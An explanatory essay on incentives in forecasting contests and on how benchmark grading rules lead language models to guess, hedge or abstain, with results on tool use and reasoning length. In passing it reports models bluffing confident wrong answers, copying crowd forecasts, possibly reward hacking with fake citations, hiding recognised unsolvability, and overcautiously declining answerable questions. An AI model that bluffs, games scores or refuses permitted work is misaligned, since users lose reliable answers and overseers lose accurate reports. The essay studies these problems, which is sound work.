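In Osband's model, competition helped a city hire a cheaper forecaster. A contest uses competition to encourage research by giving a prize to the most accurate forecaster. Suppose two people compete for $1,000 on a hundred unrelated questions, each with a prior of 50%, and the higher total quadratic score wins. The first knows nothing and answers 50% every time. If the second also does no research, they tie and her expected prize is $500. If she does research that moves each of her beliefs to 40% or 60%, and reports honestly, she wins about 84% of the time, so the research is worth about $345 to her. If the organiser instead divided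 the $1,000 into two payments of up to $500, each proportional to the forecaster's average score, the same research would be worth $5 to her.

The contest gives a much stronger incentive for the same money because a small advantage in accuracy, repeated over a hundred questions, usually decides who wins. But it also rewards her for giving less accurate reports when they help her win. If she knows that her rival will always say 50%, she is more likely to win by saying 49% or 51% instead of 40% or 60%. She then wins whenever she is right on at least 51 questions, which happens 97% of the time.

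Contestants exaggerate more often when they are similar. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give the example of two forecasters, one who believes an event has an 80% chance and another who believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, so she thinks she has a 20% chance of winning. By reporting more than 90%, she can raise that chance to 80%. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, find that people who care about beating a rival typically push their reports towards 0% or 100%.

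Exaggeration also occurs in contests with very many entrants. In a model by Ottaviani and Sørensen, which Marinovic and colleagues describe, forecasters all have the same public information about a number such as next year's inflation, and each also has a private clue. Those closest to the truth split the prize. Moving slightly away from her honest forecast barely reduces a forecaster's chance of being closest, but it means she would split the prize with fewer people if she won.

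Suppose public information points to 2% inflation, a forecaster's private clue points to 4%, and the two are equally precise. Her honest forecast is 3%. In the contest's equilibrium, she gives her clue a weight of 0.618 instead of 0.5 and reports 3.24%.

This distortion does less harm than it seems to. Anyone who knows the model can work out her clue from 3.24%. The exaggeration can even improve a simple average of the forecasts. If inflation will be 4%, thousands of independent clues will average 4%, but the honest forecasts will average only 3%, because each also includes the public information. The exaggerated forecasts will average 3.24%. Witkowski and colleagues report that Lichtendahl and others found the same effect in 2013, but note that better methods of combining forecasts outperform simple averages and can take advantage of honest reports.

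The more serious loss is wasted effort. The winner of a 2017 contest to forecast American college basketball games explained that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the submission with the best chance of a prize. The organisers learned nothing about basketball from his work on the second model. Contestants also have reason to keep their findings to themselves, or to mislead one another. Sempere suggests scoring a group on its joint forecast, which would encourage members to share. But if ten people divide the reward equally, research that earns the group $90 earns the person who does it only $9, so members again have an incentive to free-ride.

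### A lottery that keeps contestants honest

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can always give forecasters a strict reason to be honest unless it leaves something to chance. They therefore propose a lottery. With n contestants, each one's chance of winning is

1/n + (1/n) × (her score − average score of the others),

where the score comes from a strictly proper rule with payments between 0 and 1. These chances add up to one and never fall below zero. Nothing she reports affects the others' scores, so she maximises her chance of winning by maximising her own expected score. In the example of beliefs of 80% and 90%, the first forecaster has a 50.5% chance if she is honest under the quadratic rule, and 49.4% if she exaggerates to 95%.

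The lottery gives her very little reason to work. Her score is multiplied by 1/n, so with one rival, researching a hundred questions is again worth only $5 to her. Even a perfect forecaster can't raise her chance of winning above 2/n, so among a hundred contestants for a $1,000 prize, perfect forecasts are worth at most $10 more than an equal chance of winning. Sempere warns that when a lottery's payout is too flat, people have little reason to do more than enter the community median.

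A second design by Witkowski and colleagues holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent questions grows, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win the prize. Honest reporting is still the best strategy if each forecaster believes that neither the outcome of one question nor the reports on it tell her anything about another.

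The organiser can further increase the reward for effort by changing the scoring rule. The table shows what the same research is worth to the forecaster whose rival knows nothing. The last row uses the best V-shaped rule, mixed with 1% of the quadratic rule to keep it strictly proper.

| How the $1,000 prize is awarded | Value of the research |
|---|---|
| Highest total quadratic score, honest reports | $345 |
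| One lottery, quadratic scores | $5 |
| A lottery on each question, quadratic scores | $40 |
| A lottery on each question, nearly V-shaped scores | $340 |

The last design almost matches the ordinary contest without encouraging anyone to misreport, but it has the drawbacks of V-shaped rules, including the need to know the priors.

### Paying those who are right when most are wrong

Even people who never copy one another may all study the same thing. In *Optimal incentives for collective intelligence*, Mann and Helbing (2017) simulate a large population voting on a yes/no question whose answer depends on many factors, some more important than others. Each person can observe one factor and votes the way it points. Over time, people who earn little imitate those who earn more. Mann and Helbing compare three rewards.

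- Each correct voter receives a fixed amount.
- All correct voters share a fixed pot, which Mann and Helbing call a market reward.
- Correct voters receive a reward only if they are in the minority.

When each correct vote earns a fixed amount, nearly everyone ends up studying the most important factor. Splitting a pot among correct voters spreads people out, because a correct vote earns more when fewer people cast it. But with 10,000 factors, about 90% of them still get essentially no attention, and the majority is right only about 65% of the time. Spreading people evenly over all the factors would raise this to about 80%. Under minority rewards, the number of people who study each factor becomes proportional to its importance, and the majority is right almost every time. With fewer than ten factors, all three rewards give accuracy above 90%.

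Mann and Helbing conclude that prediction markets encourage herding. However, their market reward has no price, so forecasters can't see what the crowd already knows and look for something else. Hanson's market pays people for finding information the crowd doesn't already have.

The minority reward also depends on people voting as their evidence indicates, which the model assumes. Suppose a voter knows that most others will vote "yes" and thinks "yes" is 80% likely to be right. Voting "yes" would earn her nothing, while voting "no" would win the reward 20% of the time, so she does best to vote against her own belief. Once the majority is almost always right, the reward is almost never paid. Mann and Helbing expect people to move on to unsolved questions at that point, but if studying a factor cost money, they might leave before the crowd had become so accurate. Mann and Helbing call for experiments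 on how people would respond.

### AI forecasters and the crowd's estimate

ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with people, shows how hard it is to separate new information from a copied consensus. Some of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, where a crowd estimate already exists. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024), which introduced ForecastBench, reports that some models received these estimates but still performed only about as well as the median of the general public, and worse than superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments.

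The gap then closed quickly. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* put the average Brier penalty at 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for superforecasters. By 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had probably caught up. One, from the company Cassi, ranked above the superforecasters on market questions for the first time.

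Some of this accuracy may come from copying the crowd. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* quotes the benchmark's managers as saying that several language models simply copy market forecasts when their instructions include them. Good Judgment sells the services of superforecasters, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the claim about copying comes from the people who run the benchmark.

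A better test is whether a system improves on the estimate it could have copied. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* tested leading systems on 400 past ForecastBench questions against a simple method with no language model. The method repeats the crowd's estimate where there is one and otherwise uses past frequencies. Only the paper's own system beat this method by a statistically significant margin overall. The others may have had information the crowd lacked, but any improvement was too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of that size.

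Small samples are a particular problem for the comparison with people. *The copier line*, an analysis of the benchmark's data from August 2026, notes that the superforecasters' market score counts for half of their overall result but rests on only 57 resolved questions. If a forecaster had evidence that justified moving a crowd estimate of 50% by ten points on every question, the average Brier penalty, on the 0-to-1 scale, would fall by 0.01. Over 57 independent questions, the standard error of that improvement is 0.013, and it would take nearly 400 questions for the improvement to reach twice its standard error. Comparing an AI system with the crowd doesn't require superforecasters, and the benchmark has collected 423,396 resolved market forecasts from 572 entries, or about 740 per entry. It may therefore already have enough data to show which systems add to the crowd's estimate, if it scores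 them on the difference between their penalty and the crowd's.

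## How grading rules lead language models to guess, hedge or abstain

ForecastBench requires language models to give probabilities, but most tests of these models mark each answer right or wrong. Suppose such a test includes a question about a little-known historian's birthday, and the model is unsure of the answer. It can guess by answering "12 March" without expressing doubt. It can hedge by attaching a probability to that date or giving a vaguer answer, such as "in the spring". Or it can abstain by answering "I don't know". The grading rule determines which of these responses scores highest.

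### The best response under each rule

Under plain accuracy, a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns nothing. If the model's best answer has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average, so it beats abstaining whenever p is above zero. Even a random date, with a 1 in 365 chance of being the historian's birthday, scores better on average than "I don't know." *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) adds that the case for guessing is strongest in multiple-choice tests, where even a random pick will sometimes be right.

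Now suppose a wrong answer costs L points and abstaining still earns zero. Answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive only if p is above L/(1 + L). A tester who wants models to answer only when they are more than t confident should therefore set

L = t/(1 − t).

The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%.

Neither rule rewards a model for stating how unsure it is. If the tester applied the quadratic rule to the model's stated probability, the model could score well without trying, because it also chooses the answer. It could give an answer that is certainly wrong, state a probability of 0%, and earn the maximum score of 1. An honest attempt with a 70% chance of being right would earn only 0.79 on average. To prevent this, the tester can award one point for a right answer and then subtract the squared error of the stated probability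 q. A right answer then earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². The model's best strategy is to give its most likely answer and honestly state its probability p of being right, which earns p² on average. If p is 0.3, stating 30% earns 0.09 on average, while stating the same answer with certainty loses 0.40.

| Grading rule | Best response | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if right, otherwise 0 | Always guess | p |
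| 1 if right, −t/(1 − t) if wrong, 0 for abstaining | Answer if p is above t, otherwise abstain | (p − t)/(1 − t) if p is above t, otherwise 0 |
| 1 if right, 0 if wrong, minus the squared error of the stated probability | Answer and state p | p² |

Under the last rule, the reader decides whether an answer with a 60% chance of being right is good enough. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes this as a drawback of training models to state their confidence, because something outside the model must turn the number into a decision. Under a penalty, the model makes that decision itself.

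### Penalties in school exams

Some multiple-choice exams have long used a version of the penalty rule called correction for guessing. If a question has k options, a right answer earns 1 mark and a wrong one loses 1/(k − 1). With five options, a wrong answer loses a quarter of a mark, so a blind guess earns 1/5 − 4/5 × 1/4 = 0 on average. Answering raises the expected score when the chance of being right is above 1/k, or 20% here, so a student who can rule out even one option should answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) lists exams that penalise errors or used to, including India's engineering and medical entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE.

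The penalty puts students who dislike risk at a disadvantage. Suppose two students can each narrow 20 questions down to two of the five options. Answering such a question earns 0.375 marks on average, so a student who answers all 20 can expect 7.5 marks. If the other student can't bear to lose marks, she leaves them blank and gets nothing. Without the penalty, both would answer all 20 and expect 10 marks. The penalty therefore makes the exam measure willingness to take risks as well as knowledge. A student who needs a few more marks to pass may instead gamble on questions that she should leave blank.

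### Why models invent facts and keep doing so

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, ask why language models produce plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

The first half of their argument concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. They turn the trained model into a sorter, which calls a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They then imagine testing the sorter on a mixture of statements, half drawn from the documents and half picked at random from the possible errors. Even if the documents contain no errors at all,

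model's error rate ≥ 2 × sorter's error rate − (valid responses ÷ wrong responses) − calibration gap.

The last two terms are usually small. A birthday question has 364 wrong answers and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". The calibration gap is the difference between the probability the model gives to the statements it rates as likely and how often those statements occur in real text. Training to predict text tends to shrink it. The sorter's error rate is large for birthdays because no pattern separates true ones from false ones. A model that has learned to imitate its training text well will therefore invent some birthdays.

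In a simplified setting, the model's error rate is roughly at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the documents. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen once in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed.

Developers then train the model further, partly to remove such errors. According to the second half of the argument, many survive because developers use tests of plain accuracy to choose their data, methods and models. If two models have the same knowledge, but one guesses when unsure and the other abstains, the one that guesses gets a higher score on any such test.

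Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". These included SWE-bench, which tests whether models can repair software, and the expert-level questions of Humanity's Last Exam. The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to rate replies out of 10. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with some errors or hallucinations, so a bluff may score higher than "I don't know" there too. Language models used as graders also sometimes accept long, wrong answers, which further rewards bluffing.

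Kalai and colleagues argue that another specialised hallucination test would do little because the many accuracy tests would outweigh it. They want the existing tests to state in each question how confident the model should be before answering and how many points an error will lose. (They print a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3.) The same model can then do best under every penalty by changing how often it abstains, whereas if the penalty is unstated, a model that abstains often may do best under one penalty and a model that rarely abstains under another. Testers can check whether a model adjusts in this way by comparing its right and wrong answers across thresholds, without asking it for probabilities. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* likewise argues that models will keep learning to guess if the main scoreboards keep rewarding lucky guesses.

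### What each rule pays for work

The grading rule also affects how much a model gains by working on a question before it answers. This work can raise the average chance that its answer is right, because it can lead the model to a better answer. A forecaster, by contrast, can't expect evidence to raise her probability for an event on average.

Suppose the threshold is 75%, so that an error loses 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.20 on average, and one with a 95% chance scores 0.80. Checking that raises the chance from 80% to 95% therefore adds 0.60 points, compared with 0.15 under plain accuracy. On a hard question, where work would raise the chance from 30% to 70%, that work adds 0.40 points under plain accuracy but nothing with the penalty, because the model should abstain either way.

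The penalty makes checking worth four times as much only because it widens the range of scores from 1 point to 4. The tester could get the same threshold by giving 0.75 points for abstaining and nothing for an error. Checking would then be worth 0.15 again, and the work on the hard question would still be worth nothing. In a later version of their article, Kalai and colleagues call the two schemes strategically equivalent. They are equivalent for deciding whether to answer, but if the effort of working is equivalent to losing a fixed number of points, the scheme with the wider range gives a stronger incentive to work.

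In both examples, the model ends up equally confident however the work turns out. Real work often succeeds only some of the time, and the model may be able to tell whether it did. The last two rows of the table give examples.

| What the work does to the chance of being right | Plain accuracy | Errors cost 3 | Abstaining earns 0.75 | Point for a right answer, minus squared error of stated probability |
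|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises it from 80% to 95% | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Raises it from 30% to 70% | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Moves it from 80% to 95% four times in five, otherwise to 20% | 0 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Moves it from 30% to 100% half the time, otherwise to 40% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.49 |

In the third row, the check sometimes casts doubt on an answer without suggesting a better one. Under plain accuracy scoring, such a check doesn't improve the score, since the model should give the same answer whatever the check finds. With a penalty for wrong answers, the model can abstain when the check casts doubt on its answer. Penalties therefore reward checking answers near the threshold, even if the check can only catch mistakes.

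On hard questions, a penalty rewards work only if the model has some chance of finishing with confidence above the threshold. In the last row, half the attempts settle the question, so trying is worthwhile. If every attempt ended at 70% confidence, the model would do best to abstain immediately. A tester who wants models to keep trying on hard problems could lower the threshold or score stated probabilities, since the latter rewards progress from 30% to 70%.

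### What models do when errors cost points

These calculations give the best response for a model that maximises its score and can judge its own chance of being right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested actual models in the later version of their article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*. They asked the models SimpleQA's 4,326 short factual questions twice, first without mentioning the grading rule and then with the rule stated in each question.

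Two OpenAI models changed places when the questions stated a rule with no penalty, which told them to make their best guess.

| Model and instructions | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, rule not stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, rule not stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

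In the first two rows, o4-mini's accuracy is 4.6 percentage points higher than GPT-5-mini's, but its error rate is 56 percentage points higher. GPT-5-mini would score higher if the penalty for each error were more than about 0.08 points, so even a small penalty reverses the ranking and its exact size hardly matters.

GPT-5-mini's abstentions under ordinary instructions would be a mistake for a model that maximised accuracy. They also show that a developer will sometimes release a model that loses points on a popular test by abstaining, even though accuracy scores may put pressure on developers to produce models that guess.

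The same experiment, run in February 2026, included four larger models. The table gives their average scores with no penalty and with a penalty of 1 point.

| Model | Rule not stated, no penalty | Rule not stated, errors cost 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, errors cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
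| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.14 |

Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on about a third of the questions when they didn't state the grading rule, so it ranked last on accuracy but second when each error was penalised one point. Once the questions stated the penalty, Grok 4's score rose by 0.20, moving it into second place, and Claude Opus 4.5 fell back to last. Kalai and colleagues used each model's default settings and didn't equalise costs, so the table is stronger evidence that rankings change than that any one model is best.

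Stating the rule raised every model's score with the 1-point penalty. The models also abstained more as the stated threshold rose, with one exception, but they didn't abstain enough. With penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. A model that applied the threshold accurately could never average less than zero, because it would answer only when answering was worth more than abstaining. The models understood the instruction well enough to abstain more, but they were overconfident about which answers would meet the threshold.

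Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple method of reducing errors, in which the model answers each question twice and abstains if the answers disagree. When the questions didn't state the rule, this raised Gemini 3 Pro's score with a 1-point penalty from 0.43 to 0.52. But a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method, because accuracy fell from 0.71 to 0.61.

With the rule stated, the method improved scores under every penalty, including zero. But when the penalty was zero, Kalai and colleagues had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. The small improvement in accuracy, from 0.71 to 0.73 for Gemini 3 Pro, therefore came from choosing between answers, and doesn't show that a model can abstain without losing accuracy.

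Training can also change how often a model abstains. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varied the reward for answering "I don't know" during reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its responses. Moderate rewards considerably reduced wrong answers without severely hurting performance, especially in larger models.

A model trained with one fixed penalty may stay equally cautious when the stakes change. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* reports that an earlier attempt to train models on different stated thresholds did not make them behave differently at each one, and offers a training method meant to correct this. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) reports that instructions praising caution instead of confident brevity can change the mix of hedged and confidently wrong answers,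 even when the questions are equally hard. A model's score may therefore change because it applies a different threshold for answering, without any change in what it knows.

### Benchmarks that count abstentions

Some benchmarks already score errors lower than abstentions. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of abstention research, describes a measure called effective reliability, which subtracts the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones and divides by the number of questions. This is the penalty rule with a threshold of 50%. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) tests whether models can recall facts that matter in industry and academic work without searching for them. Its main index also scores a wrong answer below an abstention.

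*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that include questions with false premises, missing details or unknown answers. Larger models did little better than smaller ones. Additional training in step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, which such training covers. That finding dates from June 2025 and may not hold for every later reasoning model. Both o4-mini and GPT-5-mini reason before they answer, but one left 3% of the SimpleQA questions unanswered and the other 63%.

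A model could pass a test of only unanswerable questions by refusing everything, so a good benchmark must also count needless abstentions. *Know2Guess* (2026) does this for a group of mostly small models. Qwen3.5-9B had the highest overall reliability, at 0.57, followed by Mistral-Small-3.2-24B at 0.54, with overlapping margins of error. Both abstained on more than 90% of the questions that called for it. Of the questions they should have answered, Qwen3.5-9B declined about 6% and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B about 4%. Qwen3-8B abstained every time it should have, but it also declined 36% of the questions it should have answered.

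Llama-3-8B had the opposite fault. It answered 41% of the answerable questions correctly, not far below Mistral's 44%, but abstained on only 11% of the questions where it should have. The two models would have scored nearly the same on a test limited to answerable questions.

Counting abstentions doesn't measure how well a model states its uncertainty. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) therefore measures restraint, resistance to hallucination and calibration together. Its questions cover invented subjects, obscure facts and events more recent than the model's training data, and some leave out information needed to answer them.

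Kalai and colleagues point out in the *Nature* version that calibration alone would be a poor substitute. Humanity's Last Exam reports how far models' stated confidence differs from their accuracy. A model that gave only wrong answers, each with 0% stated confidence, would have no calibration error, while one that gave only right answers at 0% confidence would have the largest possible error.

### Objections to the incentive account

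*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name two causes of hallucination, a model's inability to recall a fact and its reward for not abstaining, but don't separate them experimentally. It proposes comparing requests for obscure but real references with requests that no real reference could satisfy. The model is about equally unable to recall an answer in both cases, but the honest response differs. The experiments with abstention rewards show that training incentives can change how often models guess, but not how much of the guessing in today's models comes from leaderboards. A leaderboard affects a model directly only if developers also train on the benchmark.

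*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) objects that the incentive account assumes that a model has some access to its own uncertainty. If the model can't distinguish what it knows from what it doesn't, a penalty for errors can't teach it when to abstain.

GPT-5-mini's results suggest that it can tell, to some extent, which questions it is likely to get wrong. Under ordinary instructions, 43% of the answers it gave were right. When told to guess, it also answered nearly all the questions it had abstained from, but the share of all questions it got right rose by only 5.8 percentage points. If its earlier answers were about as accurate the second time, only about 9% of the added guesses were right.

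*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly finds that reasoning models register internally that a problem can't be solved but often fail to say so. Better incentives could help with that failure, though they can't supply missing knowledge. The negative scores under large penalties also suggest that models' estimates of their own accuracy are still far from reliable.

Wei Xing argues in Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* that users would leave a chatbot that replied "I don't know" to 30% of their questions. He also expects computing costs to favour quick, overconfident answers, because a model needs extra computation to judge whether it is sure enough to respond.

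The 30% figure is his estimate, and the abstention rate depends on the threshold. A user who wants a best guess can ask for one, and GPT-5-mini almost always gave one when told to. But Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a threshold, so the developer has to choose a default. A company that expects users to prefer a confident answer has a commercial reason to set the default low, even if every benchmark penalises errors.

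## Whether language models do the work before they answer

A model that answers "I don't know" when asked for the historian's birthday may be honest, but if it can search the web, one search might have found the date. Before answering, a language model can often reason for longer, search, run a calculator or another program, or ask the user what he meant. These steps take resources, as the analyst's interviews did, and a rule that rewards honest answers may still give a model too little reason to take these steps.

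### Who charges for the effort

The developer or the user pays for a model's computation, and we need not assume that the model minds a long calculation as a person would. The cost changes the model's behaviour only if someone builds it into the training or limits how much computation the model may use.

In reinforcement learning, a developer can subtract the cost from the reward. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, study a simple length penalty:

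reward = (1 if right, 0 if wrong) − length of the reasoning ÷ maximum length.

Length is measured in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and is capped at 6,144 in training. The penalty for a 500-token check is about 0.08, so the check is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 8 percentage points. If the answer is already 95% likely to be right, no such check is worthwhile, because it can add at most 5 points.

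A developer can penalize searches and other tool calls in the same way. A token budget or time limit, by contrast, adds no penalty for effort up to the limit and allows none beyond it. The user, or a company that builds a product on the model, can set such limits or choose a lower reasoning setting. They can also write in the instructions that a tool is expensive. This adds no penalty, so it works only if training has taught the model to act on such instructions.

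### Searching when it helps, and only then

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) defines tool overuse as calling a tool when the model's own knowledge is enough or when the call adds no information. A model can also fail to use a tool that would have helped. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) tested commercial products for both faults with 400 multiple-choice questions. Half were about news from 17 and 18 November 2025, which was probably too recent for the models' training data, and half were about widely known facts. Every question offered "not enough information" as an option, and each product could decide whether to use its own search tool.

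GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of the news questions but on only 2 of the 200 general ones. Mistral Small searched on 39 of 191 news questions, but got 38 of those right. The table shows results for the news questions.

| Product | Right, no search tool | Right, with search tool | Abstained, with search tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 37% | 83% | 14% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 24% | 83% | 16% |
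| Mistral Small | 39% | 42% | 47% |

Pathirage and Srijomkwan add a point when a product searches and answers correctly. They subtract a point when it doesn't search, unless it still gives the right answer for the right reason. An unsuccessful search scores zero. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast averaged about 0.72 per news question, and Mistral Small averaged −0.51.

The comparison isn't entirely fair. Mistral's instructions included a sentence limiting searches to current information and obscure facts it didn't know, but a fault in the test software left that sentence out of GPT-5 mini's instructions. The two better products also relied partly on how the questions were worded, scoring at least 0.83 on those that contained a year or a word such as "recent" but less than 0.6 on the rest.

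Other models call tools too readily. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, gave six open models tasks ranging from simple sums to problems they could almost never solve unaided. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks. When the instructions described the tools as expensive, Qwen3-4B cut necessary calls as well as unnecessary ones. For each call it cut per task, its accuracy fell by 17 percentage points on easy tasks and 42 on hard ones. Llama-3.3-70B, however, made fewer calls with almost no loss of accuracy.

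The models' internal states contained better information about when to use a tool than their behaviour suggested. Sun and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict, from those states before the reply began, whether the model would fail without a tool. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the classifier ranked them correctly 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. They then used its prediction to start each reply with a sentence either for or against using the tool. This cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7%.

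Merely offering a model a tool can also stop it from answering questions it could otherwise answer. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, asked six models 500 easy questions, with and without a related tool that couldn't help. The models answered 98.2% correctly without the tool and 63.5% with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4% even though it called the tool in only 7.8% of trials, so a test that counted only needless tool calls would have missed most of its failures. It could name an anemometer when it had no tool, but with a weather tool available it replied that it could only provide weather information. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-OSS 20B were almost unaffected. Adding one sentence to the instructions recovered most of the lost answers.

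### What penalties do to accuracy and checking

To discourage only needless tool calls, a developer needs to know how many calls a question requires. Two training methods estimate that number from the model's own successful attempts. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) finds the fewest calls in any successful attempt at the task and reduces the reward as the number of calls rises above that minimum. *LightSearcher* (2025) also records the fewest calls that led to a correct answer, but is designed to penalise extra calls only on questions the model can answer from its own knowledge.

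A lucky guess can make the estimate of how many searches a question needs too low. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of guessing the answer without searching. In 16 attempts without a search, the chance of at least one correct guess is 81%. One correct guess would lower the estimate to zero, and the penalty would then apply to any attempt that looked up the answer. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) instead starts from a known solution and leaves some slack. If the solution takes four calls, the model can make six without penalty.

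Length penalties raise a similar problem. He et al. sampled many answers to each mathematics question and found that length affected accuracy mainly on questions the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. On those questions, accuracy was highest near the average length of the right answers and fell when the reasoning was much shorter or longer.

When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B with the simple penalty, its reasoning at first became shorter without losing accuracy. Later, the average length rose again, mainly because wrong answers grew longer. They suspect that the penalty had damaged the model's ability to complete a solution.

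The training method can also magnify a small length penalty, because it compares several attempts at the same question and rescales the differences between their rewards. If every attempt is right, their rewards differ only because of length, so after rescaling, the shorter ones gain just as much from a tiny penalty as from a large one. CARE, the method He and colleagues propose, avoids this by comparing the shorter half of the attempts with the longer half. It rewards whichever length was more accurate and ignores length when the two halves did equally well. The table gives averages for Qwen3-4B on four mathematics benchmarks.

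| Training | Right | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 52.7% | 11,078 |
| Reward for right answers only | 54.8% | 7,767 |
| ALP, penalty based on how often the model solves the question | 54.9% | 7,389 |
| DAST, penalty based on estimated difficulty | 44.1% | 11,811 |
| CARE | 57.4% | 6,907 |

Most of the saving in tokens comes from training without a length penalty. The 6,144-token training limit may explain part of that, because an answer that ran out of space received no reward. DAST performed badly here, but on the larger Qwen3-8B it came within two points of training on right answers alone.

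Whether a penalty removes useful checking depends on how often checks change the answer. *First Try Matters* (2025) finds that most of the reflection in models' reasoning leaves the answer unchanged. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) reports that an adaptive length penalty reduced redundant checking with little loss of accuracy, even outside mathematics. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) reports shorter answers from small models on easy and medium mathematics questions, at almost the same accuracy.

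However, *First Try Matters* also finds that training a model on examples with more reflection makes it more accurate, so reflection may be useful in training even when it seems redundant in an answer. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) reports that accuracy falls as words such as "wait" and "hmm" become more frequent. This is weak evidence that reflection lowers accuracy, because models also produce more of these words on harder problems.

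### What a higher reasoning setting buys

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) compared three reasoning settings of OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 model, on a benchmark of 1,188 questions. Half the questions have answers, and half are unanswerable because they concern the unknown future, contain a false premise or omit essential information. The paper's measure of resource use counts each token the model writes as 1, each token it reads as 0.25 and each search as 500.

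| Reasoning setting | Right on answerable questions | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Cost per correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 74.1% | 46.6% | 517 |
| Medium | 74.3% | 46.2% | 1,003 |
| High | 74.6% | 45.4% | 1,492 |

On 1,000 such questions, the high setting would give two or three more right answers and six fewer correct abstentions than the low setting, at nearly three times the cost. The differences in accuracy could be due to chance, but the difference in cost could not. Longer reasoning can't supply a fact that the model has neither learned nor found, so the benefit might be much larger on a test of difficult mathematics. Newer models may also make better use of the extra reasoning.

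Searching helped more than reasoning for longer. Across nine models, access to search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the rate of correct abstention from 54.7% to 47.7%. For o4-mini, accuracy rose substantially with the first search and stopped rising after about seven, while the cost kept growing.

### Asking the user

Sometimes only the user has the missing information. If he asks for "the sales report" and the company has two, the model must ask which one he means or guess. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask clarifying questions.

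Models differ greatly in how often they ask for missing information. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models each worked through 100 sessions of simulated office tasks with information missing, and could ask the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did ask, their first question came on average 43% and 50% of the way through the work, respectively. By then, they might already have done a good deal of work based on a wrong assumption.

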